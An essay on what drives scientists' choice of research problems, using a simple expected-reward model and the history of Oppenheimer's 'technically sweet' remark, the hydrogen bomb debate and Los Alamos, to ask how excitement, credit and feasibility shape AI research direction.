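# Demonstrations, leaderboards and the "technically sweet" motive in the choice of AI research

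## How researchers choose what to work on

In 1954 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a government hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only afterwards. People now apply the remark to artificial intelligence (AI), usually to complain that researchers build more powerful systems because the work is exciting and leave the consequences for later. This complaint combines several different reasons for working on a problem. A researcher may enjoy the problem, may have learned that somebody else has shown it to be solvable, or may want to impress an audience, win a contest or reach the top of a ranking. A remedy that addresses one of these reasons may do nothing about another.

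Demonstrations, leaderboards and the "technically sweet" motive all bear on how researchers decide what to work on next, which sociologists and philosophers of science call problem choice. Many such decisions together make up a research direction, the kind of problem or ability to which a researcher, a laboratory or a whole field gives its time and money. In AI, much of the argument about direction concerns the balance between safety and capabilities, which are the things a system can do, whether or not it does them safely. For example, finding security holes in software is a capability, while keeping thieves from using that capability is a safety problem that different people may be working on.

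### Credit, puzzles and the art of the soluble

In a classic 1957 account, the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote that a scientist's reward for a discovery is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it, rather than ownership of the kind a patent gives an inventor. Recognition goes mainly to whoever publishes first, so scientists race each other and quarrel over priority, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Later philosophers of science developed this into the idea of a "credit economy", in which scientists respond to academic credit the way other people respond to money, as *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) explains.

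*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much being first is worth in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and must deposit each result in a shared database before they publish. Because the database hides new entries for some months, Hill and Stein could identify 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work. The paper that came second received 21 percent fewer citations, a real penalty but far from winner-take-all, since it still received 44 percent of the pair's total. The 822 scientists in the field whom Hill and Stein surveyed predicted a penalty of 59 percent. They also put the chance that a rival would overtake them between submission and publication at 27 percent, when the records showed 3 percent. The study covers only one field, in which each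 question has a single right answer, but it shows that the reward scientists expect when they choose a project can be far from the one they will get.

Credit explains why a scientist wants to solve something, but not why she picks one problem over another. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that most research is puzzle-solving. A puzzle tests skill, so it must have a solution, and it needs rules about what counts as solving it, but it need not matter in itself. Kuhn wrote that pressing problems such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution, and compared them to a jigsaw whose pieces come from two different boxes. Once a field settles on its methods, it has a supply of puzzles, but it can lose touch with socially important questions that cannot be framed as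 puzzles. Kuhn thought that individual scientists are driven by the conviction that, with enough skill, they will solve something nobody has solved before, or solved so well.

The biologist Peter Medawar made a similar point when he called research "the art of the soluble", in a 1964 book review according to the quotation website Today in Science History. He wrote that no scientist is admired for failing at a problem beyond her competence, and that good scientists take on the most important problems they think they can solve. His next sentence, quoted in Taylor's *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (2008), gives this as the reason some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research. Medawar also said, in another remark reproduced by Today in Science History, that the answer to a problem must matter to science or to mankind, but in his view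 importance comes into play only among problems that look soluble.

In *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the text of a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming went further and made solubility part of what "important" means. Nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, although any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He said they were not important problems because nobody had an attack on them: "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important". The biologist Uri Alon later gave similar but gentler advice in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009), which rates problems on feasibility and interest and rules out any problem that another beats on both. Interest here means how much new knowledge the project should yield, so a researcher could follow the procedure exactly without asking how anyone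 will use the answer.

### A simple model

These accounts fit into a short sum. It is an illustration, and its numbers are imaginary. Suppose that a researcher picks whichever project has the highest value of

p × R + E − K

where p is the chance of success as she judges it, R is the reward in credit and money if the project succeeds, E is the enjoyment of doing the work, and K is the cost, including the other work she gives up. Merton's subject was R. Medawar and Hamming insisted on p. Kuhn's puzzle-solver has a high p and a high E, and may not care much about the rest.

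Suppose a researcher is choosing between two AI projects. The capability project would make a system able to do something new. It would bring a large reward if it worked, but it will probably fail. The safety project would make an existing system more reliable. It is cheaper and more likely to work, but would bring her less glory. Later, another laboratory publishes a feasibility proof for the capability project, a result showing that the thing can be done, whether or not it is useful yet.

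| Project | p | R | E | K | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability project | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Safety project | 0.3 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| Capability project after the feasibility proof | 0.6 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 45 |

At the start she chooses the safety project, by 13 to 5. After the proof she chooses the capability project, by 45 to 13. Only her estimate of p has changed, and a smaller increase would have been enough, since the capability project overtakes the safety project once p passes 0.28. Getting her to switch back would be much harder. With everything else fixed, the safety project would need a reward of about 167 instead of 60, or a 0.83 chance of success instead of 0.3.

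The sum leaves out harm to others. Suppose that the capability project does damage worth 50 to people outside the laboratory, averaged over success and failure. Subtracting that from the project's value of 45 leaves a net loss of 5, but the researcher still picks it. She need not be callous to do so. She may think that the damage is someone else's responsibility, or that there will be time to deal with it later, which is roughly what Oppenheimer described. Harm enters the sum only when someone converts it into one of the four terms, for instance with a fine that raises K. The sum also undervalues the safety project, because most of its benefits go to people outside the laboratory, and she counts those benefits only to the extent that they earn her credit.

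The pressures that people lump together under "technically sweet" affect different terms. Sweetness raises E, the enjoyment of the work. Enjoyment would have to rise from 10 to more than 18 for a researcher to choose the capability project without any feasibility proof. Because E is not multiplied by p, the chance of success, a sweet problem can attract people who do not expect to solve it. Feasibility proofs affect p. Demonstrations (prepared showings of a technology meant to convince an audience), contests and public rankings mainly affect R, the reward, because they bring prizes, funding and fame to whoever does well. A single event can affect two terms, as when a public demonstration is also the first evidence that the technology works.

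Because the sum multiplies p by R, the two also reinforce each other. A prize that adds 40 to the reward is worth 8 to the researcher when p is 0.2 and 24 when p is 0.6, so a prize should most strongly attract researchers to problems they already believe they can solve.

### How well the sum fits real scientists

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, came close to working out p × R from real papers. They classified about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts by whether they studied a known relationship between chemicals, a new relationship, or a chemical new to the literature. Papers that repeated known relationships received 8.38 citations on average, papers with new relationships 11.00, and papers with new chemicals 12.90. So a project on a new relationship matches a repeat in expected citations only if it succeeds at least 76 percent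 as often, and a project on a new chemical only if it succeeds at least 65 percent as often. Foster and colleagues thought such success rates unlikely, which makes the safe project the better choice. Most work was safe in this sense, as about 86 percent of the links between chemicals in the literature were repeats.

Two of the findings fit less well with the idea that scientists choose projects by calculating the likely rewards. First, scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the hope of a great success, since prizewinners' papers contained more new chemicals and relationships than other people's. Enjoyment of a new problem would also explain it, and citation counts cannot distinguish the two explanations. The study also covered only projects that ended in a paper, so its success rates are a matter of judgement. Second, the mix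 of safe and risky work barely changed between 1983 and 2008, although unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 times as numerous as known ones. Scientists who recalculated each year would presumably have shifted a little, so habit looks like a better description of what they did.

Work that brings credit can spread through a field without any scientist choosing it for the credit. In the simulations of *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, the credit that laboratories accumulate helps determine whose students get jobs, and those students continue in their advisers' style.

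The sum also treats p and K as fixed for each project, but a researcher partly sets them herself. In the economic model of *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), she chooses both a question and how much effort to spend on it. A question close to existing knowledge takes little effort and is likely to yield an answer. For a question further away, she must either put in more effort or accept a lower chance of success. In this model, a feasibility proof adds a result far from existing knowledge, so that some questions that used to be remote are now close to something known.

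### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is competition between researchers. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models a race in which only the first to solve a problem gets the prize, and each scientist's chance of winning is her share of the total skill and resources in the race. In its example, three linguists consider decoding a Stone Age inscription. Alice has 10 units of skill and resources, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The solution is worth 20, entry costs 4, and time spent on the problem has a further cost. Carol would expect to gain 11 if she worked alone but lose about 0.8 if she competed with Alice and Bob, so she stays out. If the inscription were five times easier, by the same formula she would break even against both of them. Easier problems therefore attract more competitors, which lowers each one's chance of winning.

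Whoever publishes a feasibility proof may take much of the credit, leaving less for those who follow. In the two-project example, the researcher still switches away from safety after the proof if the remaining reward is above about 47, and stays if it is below. Bergstrom and colleagues found that publishing partial results can even delay the full solution, because some scientists drop out once the easy stages are over.

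Fear of rivals also influences what scientists choose to work on. The sum gives staying out a value of zero, but a scientist who dreads seeing someone else succeed counts staying out as a loss. In *True Science*, published in the London Review of Books, the biochemist Max Perutz recalled that during his 22 years of work on the structure of haemoglobin he often feared someone else would solve it first. Such fear also affects how scientists work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors, and that competition pushes scientists to stop early. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months faster, and their work was significantly worse.

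Duty is also missing. Adding it as a fifth term would misdescribe some people, because a physicist who will not work on weapons at any salary refuses to weigh duty against other motives. Kuhn listed the desire to be useful among the motives that bring people into science, but said that a scientist working on a research problem is almost never doing anything useful in that sense, and that by then a different motive has taken over. If he was right, duty is most likely to influence researchers before they begin the work.

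Finally, many researchers do not choose what they work on. Alon admits this about academic science, and in industry it is normal. Hamming recalled that a boss at Bell Laboratories ordered him to drop a group of scientists' calculations and finish a military job by Friday. He finished it, then made the boss watch the customer go home that day without collecting the answers, and after that he set his own deadlines. Few employees have that much leverage. Where managers assign the work, the sum has to describe the manager instead. R becomes the company's revenue and standing with investors, and E shrinks because someone else has the pleasure of solving the problem. A sweet problem may then matter to the company chiefly because it helps recruit and keep the people who want to work on it.

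## What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

Oppenheimer made the remark on 13 April 1954, on the second day of a hearing about whether he was a security risk. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, had withdrawn his access to secret work, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was central to the case. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised the AEC against building the bomb. By the middle of 1951 he supported the project, and at the hearing he had to explain the change.

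Oppenheimer explained that the design of the hydrogen bomb had changed, and that the new one was "technically sweet". He could not imagine that his committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if the committee had known then what it learned by early 1951, although he thought some of the other members might disagree. His line about going ahead first and arguing afterwards is usually quoted to support a much broader claim. He was talking about the tone of that report and mentioned the atomic bomb only as a comparison, and he was not explaining why anybody had started work on either weapon.

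He returned to the subject on 16 April. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", so people could argue that they did not want the bomb even if they could have it. In the Cornell University Press edition of the hearing, he called the 1951 programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The remaining questions, he said, were the military, political and humane ones of what to do with the bomb once they had it. It is unclear what "that" refers to. If it refers to whether the programme made technical sense, Oppenheimer meant only that the engineering objections had gone. If it refers to whether the country should want the bomb at all, he meant that a good enough design had ended the argument against building it.

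The pronoun is weak evidence, because the stenographer misheard Oppenheimer at least once. In the testimony of 13 April, the transcript has him saying that "you can't make an anomalous rise twice", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*. The AEC also cut secret passages from the version it released in June 1954. The full text came out sixty years later, in 19 volumes, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

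"Sweet" could mean three things. It could mean that the idea was a pleasure to work on, which would raise E, the enjoyment, in the sum p × R + E − K. It could mean news that the bomb would work, which would raise p, the chance of success, and perhaps lower K, the cost. Or it could mean that people who thought the bomb wrong lost the will to say so. The sum can't represent this last meaning because it leaves out harm and duty. People who quote Oppenheimer against AI researchers mostly mean the first, but his testimony is mostly about the other two. The physicists who argued over the hydrogen bomb changed sides several times between 1942 and 1952, so the dates of those changes can help distinguish the three meanings.

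### From a lunch in 1942 to Truman's order

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb fuses light ones, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion needs so much heat that physicists planned to use an atomic bomb to start it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the hydrogen bomb project to a lunch in early 1942 between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller. Oppenheimer's circle then expected the atomic bomb to be fairly trivial, more a challenge for industry than for scientists. The hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, looked harder and more interesting.

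They were wrong about the atomic bomb, and the Super soon had problems of its own. By February 1944, scientists at Los Alamos feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to reach the hundreds of millions of degrees required. Adding tritium, another form of hydrogen, would lower the temperature needed, but tritium was extremely difficult to produce. Los Alamos gave the Super a low priority for the rest of the war, although Teller spent most of the last year working on it anyway.

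Before Hiroshima, none of the Los Alamos scientists expressed any moral doubt about the Super. In June 1945 a panel advising the Secretary of War, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, recommended work on fusion weapons that might release a thousand times the energy of the fission bombs then under construction. That August, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the panel still called the technical prospects "quite favorable". But in September they advised against developing the weapon. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won by using it.

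Then relations with the Soviet Union worsened. After talks on international control of atomic energy failed at the end of 1946, Fermi began to urge work on the Super, and Oppenheimer uneasily went along. Very little work followed. Teller later counted only three senior physicists on the project between 1947 and 1949, one for eight months, one for one month, and himself for about two.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, Lawrence, Teller and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez campaigned for an urgent hydrogen bomb programme, and the AEC asked Oppenheimer's committee for advice. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, that he was not sure "the miserable thing will work" but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. Conant was the most determined opponent on the committee and had said the country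 would build the bomb "over my dead body". Nine days after the letter, Oppenheimer signed a statement that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. He later gave Conant's influence as a reason for signing.

No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the Super, partly for technical reasons. The committee knew of no experiment short of a full test that would show whether a given design worked, and it could not tell whether a Super would do more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. But the members thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Six of the eight who attended, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that mankind would be "far better off not to have a demonstration of the feasibility" in the present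 climate of world opinion. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, in a separate statement, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a joint pledge with other nations not to develop it. The report described their position as conditional on the Soviet reply.

When Oppenheimer contrasted a tortured programme with a sweet one, he left out his committee's estimate that the hydrogen bomb would probably work. The committee opposed the weapon anyway.

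The technical case against the Super was still useful because it let critics oppose the bomb as a poor use of resources without having to persuade generals that it was immoral. In December 1949 Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, calculated that each Super would use enough material and reactor time for eight atomic bombs, while thirty atomic bombs could probably do the same job against any realistic target.

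Secretary of State Dean Acheson did not see how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting, President Harry Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the bomb. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, Truman secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to build the weapon.

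### The design that failed and the design that worked

The president's order alone did not bring the critics back to Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during World War II, told its director, Norris Bradbury, in February 1950 that developing the weapon was morally wrong, but that a war might change his mind. Bradbury complained that men like Oppenheimer and Bethe, whom other physicists followed, lacked enthusiasm. War broke out in Korea that June, and China entered it five months later. Bethe and other holdouts then reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, though Bethe still hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

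For a while Oppenheimer seemed likely to get his wish. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was calculating how hard the fuel would be to ignite, and Fermi, a few months after calling the weapon evil, came to Los Alamos to work with him. Their results indicated that even if the deuterium ignited, the burning would die out. Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising, and in November 1950 the AEC's chairman told Congress that making a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or a hundred and fifty ordinary atomic bombs. Ulam recalled that the bad news once made Teller cry and that Oppenheimer seemed "rather glad" to hear it. A panel under Oppenheimer concluded that the weapon was unlikely within five years.

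Early in 1951 Ulam took a new idea to Teller, who combined it with work of his own. The details are still partly secret, but Galison and Bernstein reconstruct two steps from later comments. The first was to use the atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen, rather than to heat it as in earlier designs, because nuclei packed closely together fuse more readily. The second was to compress it with the X-rays that the atomic bomb gives off, which could squeeze a large volume of fuel to the required density. Teller and Ulam reported the idea on 9 March, and by 4 April Teller had a new type of bomb on paper. This idea, which Oppenheimer called sweet, made a project that had looked ruinously expensive and perhaps impossible look cheap, practical and almost unlimited in power.

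In June 1951 Oppenheimer hosted a conference in Princeton to assess the programme. The organisers had left Teller off the list of speakers, but he insisted on presenting the design. By Teller's own account, Oppenheimer "warmly supported this new approach". Bethe then joined the work in earnest, and Fermi and Rabi, who had called the bomb evil in any light, joined at least part time.

Some resistance remained in 1952, when Acheson set up an arms control panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war. The panel went further than Acheson expected and tried to prevent the first full test, due that autumn. It argued that nobody could develop the weapon without testing, and that before the first test there might still be a chance of agreeing with the Soviet Union on a ban. No one in authority in Washington supported the panel. Truman wanted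 a brief delay to keep the test out of the presidential election campaign, but he gave it up when AEC advisers said that even this would be too wasteful. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, which was the size of a house, on schedule.

### Who changed sides, and when

The table shows the positions of four of the physicists at six moments, based on Galison and Bernstein's account. Teller has no row because he favoured the weapon throughout.

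| | June 1945 | Sept. 1945 | 1947–48 | 30 Oct. 1949 | Late 1950 | After the idea of 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Uneasily for | Against | Sceptical | For |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviets held back too | Working on it | Working on it |
| Bethe | No objection | No objection | No objection | Against | Reluctant consultant | Working on it |
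| Lawrence | For | Against | Little interest | For | For | For |

Most of the changes of mind about the hydrogen bomb came before the "technically sweet" idea existed. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer turned against the bomb after Hiroshima, and Fermi and Oppenheimer came back to it when talks with the Soviet Union broke down. After the Soviet test in 1949, Lawrence supported the bomb and Oppenheimer opposed it, though the design had barely changed. It is therefore hard to explain these reversals by the quality of the physics.

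Pleasure in the idea is the weakest explanation for who joined. Galison and Bernstein write that in 1945 many physicists were entranced by the prospect of making a fusion chain reaction on earth, which until then had existed only in the heavens. But the panel advised against the weapon that September. In 1950, when Teller and Bradbury were short of theorists, the arguments that brought people in were about war. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist then on sabbatical in Europe, did not want to join. He recalled that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr changed his mind over breakfast by asking whether Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. In March 1951, Wheeler wrote to recruit his former student Richard Feynman and put the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more, but Feynman still declined. Wheeler sent the letter three weeks after Teller and Ulam's report, though he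 could hardly have described a secret design in it.

Enjoyment may have mattered more to those already there. Galison and Bernstein write that the new design attracted some physicists for purely technical reasons, but they do not say how many. Ulam comes closest to the popular picture of the scientist who simply wants to know. He never had moral doubts about the work and thought that calculating physical phenomena could not be immoral. Even he believed that one should not start projects that might lead to horrible ends, but he argued that once the possibility existed, it was better to find out whether it was real. Because Ulam had no objection to the work in the first place, his case cannot show that a technically sweet idea overcomes objections.

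The news that the bomb would work better explains why the scientists changed their minds. Galison and Bernstein call the idea of 1951 the real turning point for most of them, and its timing fits Bethe well. He had always said that he might work on the bomb if the Soviet Union looked likely to get it first. While the design was failing, he could hope that nobody would ever build one. But a design that worked for the Americans would presumably work for Soviet physicists too. His reasoning is close to one of the three forms of technological imperative that Galison and Bernstein find in the debate, in which somebody will build the bomb if it can be built. The chance of success had risen for both sides, so staying out now looked to him like a loss.

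The news that a hydrogen bomb would probably work had much less effect when the politics were different. In April 1946 a conference at Los Alamos, with Teller among the authors of its report, concluded that a superbomb could probably be built and would work, but few people apart from Teller pressed for it. There were reasons to discount the finding, because Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi had stayed away and the physicist Philip Morrison had warned beforehand that the work so far was "ingenious but uncritical". But the 1949 committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which was unenthusiastic about the bomb, also put the odds of success above one half. A high chance of success was therefore not enough to make these men build the bomb in 1945 or 1949. By 1951 the Soviet Union also had an atomic bomb, there was a war in Korea, and the president had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

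Fermi went to work on the Super after Truman's order, at a time when his own calculations were making it look less likely to work. The Teller–Ulam design cannot be what first drew him in, because it came later. He may have felt that the elected government had settled the matter. He may also simply have wanted the answer, since he had said in 1948 that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities". The dates are consistent with either motive.

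The claim that sweetness takes away the will to object is the most troubling version and the closest to Oppenheimer's words. Some of the record supports it. Open argument among the scientists died down in 1951, and Oppenheimer, who had signed a statement that the weapon should never exist, backed it within weeks of seeing a workable design. The new design also removed the argument that the Super was not worth its cost. Opponents now had to tell generals and senators that the United States should refuse a cheap and practical weapon because it was wrong.

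Yet Oppenheimer did not stop objecting. A year after the Princeton conference he was on the panel that tried to prevent the first test, and his enemies never believed that he had come round. The chemist Harold Urey told Truman in June 1952 that Oppenheimer had obstructed the bomb in a "continuous and determined way" even after the decision to build it. Conant, whose time on the advisory committee ended that month, wrote in his diary of "a bad business now threatening to become really bad". These men had lost the argument, and most of them no longer had an official position from which to continue it. Galison and Bernstein say that the debate subsided as it became clear that further open opposition was futile, so silence under a presidential order is poor evidence of what people had come to believe.

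Oppenheimer was also, in effect, on trial for his 1949 advice. By attributing that advice to a bad design, he made it look like sound technical judgement that he had revised when the facts changed. Citing genocide would have been less welcome at the hearing. His testimony was not necessarily false, but he had a reason to stress the physics, and his own committee's report had stressed the slaughter of civilians at least as much.

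His comparison with the atomic bomb is even weaker evidence for the power of a sweet idea. He was right that scientists built the bomb first and argued about it later. Virtually none challenged it before the defeat of Germany, and the main debate came after Nagasaki. But that order doesn't show that they found the work sweet. They had begun the project because they feared a German bomb, and in 1942 Oppenheimer's circle thought the atomic bomb less technically interesting than the hydrogen bomb.

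### Whether the idea was an accident

If a good design did help to end the argument, it matters whether anyone could have predicted that design. Bethe and Teller disagreed about this for years. In a memorandum of May 1952, Bethe wrote that the idea came from "a series of accidents". He argued that the calculations of Ulam and Fermi were the logical steps in the programme, and that they would have led nearly every scientist to give up. In his view, only Teller's stubborn belief in the project had kept it going, and the inspiration that rescued it was unpredictable. Bethe concluded that more money and more physicists would not have produced the bomb any sooner.

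Teller thought his idea had grown naturally out of earlier work. If so, a serious effort at Los Alamos would have found it much earlier, perhaps in 1946 or 1947. Galison and Bernstein point out the oddity that Teller's critics insisted on his genius while Teller played it down. Each side had a reason, because if the idea was a stroke of genius, neither Oppenheimer nor anyone else had caused a delay, but if it was a natural step, the people who had neglected the project were to blame for the lost years.

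Later history does not settle the dispute. The Soviet Union exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so others besides Teller and Ulam could find the idea. By then, however, Soviet physicists knew that the Americans had succeeded, and it is much easier to look for something you know is there.

By Bethe's account, the 1949 committee could not have considered the "technically sweet" design because it did not exist yet, and the physicists who refused to work on the Super probably delayed it very little. Teller thought their refusal had far more effect. He had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, and that they could only delay it by some years. At the 1954 hearing he testified that with Oppenheimer's moral support from 1945, the country would have had the weapon about four years earlier. He meant this as an accusation, but it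 is also the largest estimate anyone in the dispute gave of how long the objectors delayed the weapon.

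## Interest in the problem as a motive

The physicists who argued over the hydrogen bomb had so many reasons for changing sides that it is hard to isolate the effect of enjoying the work. Los Alamos in the last months of the war with Germany comes closer to an experiment. By the end of 1944 the scientists there had little reason to fear a German bomb, yet nearly all of them kept working.

### Los Alamos after Germany dropped out

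Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left the Manhattan Project. He had wanted the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. No other scientist left on moral grounds, according to the mathematician John Lamperti in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012).

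Rotblat wondered why others who had joined for the same reason stayed. The answer he heard most often was curiosity, a strong urge to find out whether the theoretical calculations were right. These colleagues thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima only three weeks after that test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and were willing to put off the debate until peace came. Still others agreed the project should have stopped but feared taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat believed that all these people together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

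Rotblat's account is the nearest thing to a survey of motives at Los Alamos, and curiosity comes first in it. But he gave no numbers, and he was writing forty years later. He was not free to discuss the subject after he announced that he wanted to leave, so he relied on earlier conversations and on much later ones. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he described the motive a little differently, saying his colleagues felt that, having gone so far, they would like to see whether the calculations worked in practice. Wanting to finish because one has gone so far is a separate motive from curiosity, since people also feel it about dull jobs.

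Rotblat's own departure shows that a stated reason could be misleading. Intelligence officers had a file alleging that he was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that the reports were fabrications, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he hide his reason for leaving. He and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Anyone who asked about him at Los Alamos in 1945 presumably heard that story.

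Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, had been a pacifist before the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with army intelligence, then attended and dominated the discussion. About twenty people argued over why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. They agreed to continue. The founding conference of the United Nations was due in April 1945, and they thought that delegates who did not know about the bomb would design a bad peace. They also suspected that the military would try to keep the weapon secret after the war unless it had been dramatically demonstrated. Wilson calls this conclusion a "rationalization".

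Wilson had earlier told a different story. Lamperti quotes a 1970 article in which Wilson wondered why the defeat of Germany had not made him re-examine his part in the work. He wrote that "the thought never occurred" to him and that, as far as he knew, none of his friends raised the question either. In a 1980 documentary he said that he would like to have stopped and could not understand why he hadn't. The accounts can be reconciled if the group regarded the matter as closed by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, since Wilson thought the meeting took place between January and April. But he must have had the thought at least once to call a meeting about why the work was continuing. The 1982 interviewer also asked whether the work was just too much fun to stop. Wilson answered by talking about the meeting and about Niels Bohr, whom he called almost the conscience of the project, and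 neither accepted nor rejected the suggestion.

Wilson had recruited Richard Feynman, then a graduate student at Princeton. Feynman says in *Los Alamos From Below* that he "worried about no big decisions" while he was there. He had joined because Germany might get the bomb, and he said decades later that he had not reconsidered when that reason disappeared.

Feynman's remark and Wilson's 1970 article describe people who continued their work without deciding to. The sum p × R + E − K describes someone comparing projects, but a person in the middle of a project may not compare it with anything, particularly in wartime at an isolated army site that he needs permission to leave. Recollections are reasonable evidence that people made no such comparison, because people have little to gain by admitting that they did not think. They are much worse evidence of how strong a motive was. To know how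 far enjoyment kept Feynman at Los Alamos, we would have to know whether he would have stayed if the work had bored him, and he could not have known that himself.

Choices about whether to join are a little more informative. I. I. Rabi turned down Oppenheimer's offer to make him associate director of Los Alamos and stayed with radar research in Massachusetts. He told Oppenheimer that he was very serious about the war and that the country could lose it with insufficient radar. His refusal suggests that physicists didn't simply follow the most exciting problem, but he had other reasons to stay. Lamperti also reports that Rabi's wife did not want to move, that they thought it would be bad for their children, and that he disliked bombing. The bomb also looked like a long shot, and Robert Bacher, another radar physicist, said many colleagues thought it a "fool's project". Since all these reasons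 favored staying, Rabi's choice doesn't show which mattered most.

### What scientists will give up

One way to separate scientists' motives is to compare job offers that differ in salary and working conditions. The economist Scott Stern did this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999). He surveyed biologists looking for permanent jobs, most of them finishing postdocs, and analyzed the 166 offers received by the 66 who had two or more research offers. For each offer he recorded the salary and whether the scientist could publish results and continue existing projects. If scientists care about publishing, employers who allow it should be able to pay them less.

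Stern found that among offers made to the same biologist, those that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less. On the average offer of a little over $60,000, that is about $15,000 a year. Across all the biologists, he found almost no relation between pay and permission to publish, but better scientists tend to attract offers that are better in every respect, which could hide a trade-off.

The figure is uncertain because more than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, and the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. The discount was smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out academic jobs. Stern also recorded what employers offered rather than what scientists would have accepted. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering to choose between publishing and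 higher pay. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but others did not share that preference. An average discount can therefore hide the fact that some scientists would give up a lot of pay to publish and others none.

Stern's results also bear on the difference between credit and enjoyment. Publishing brings credit and helps with the next job. Permission to continue one's own research is closer to enjoyment, because it lets a scientist stay with a problem she already likes. Jobs that gave this permission also paid less, but the difference lost its statistical significance once Stern allowed for the type of employer, such as a university, a hospital or a new company. The lower pay in jobs that allowed publishing remained significant after the same adjustment. The study therefore gives better evidence that scientists accept lower pay for credit than that they accept it for interest. It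 can't show how much pay they would give up to do research at all, because Stern excluded offers from outside research, such as management consulting, and enjoyment might matter most in that choice.

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, studied motives using an American government survey of 1,707 people with doctorates who did research and development in companies. Respondents rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 to 4. Intellectual challenge came first, averaging 3.75, followed by independence at 3.56 and salary at 3.49. Advancement, job security and responsibility came next, and contribution to society was last at 3.25. People who cared more about challenge, independence or salary also applied for more patents, and the relationship was strongest for challenge. Those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to apply for fewer.

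People who worked longer hours had more patents, but hours did not explain the link between patents and motives such as love of a challenge. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that motives affect the kind of effort people make, for instance which projects they choose or how hard they think in a given hour. If so, enjoyment could influence the direction of research even in a company where everyone works the same hours.

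The ratings are weaker evidence of the relative strength of the motives. Challenge and salary differ by only a quarter of a point, and scientists may find it more flattering to care about hard problems than about money. The seven features did not include recognition or being first, so the ratings don't cover credit, the motive for which Stern found the best evidence. The ratings also describe jobs in general, so they don't show what a scientist who rates contribution to society at 3 and challenge at 4 would do if an absorbing project looked harmful.

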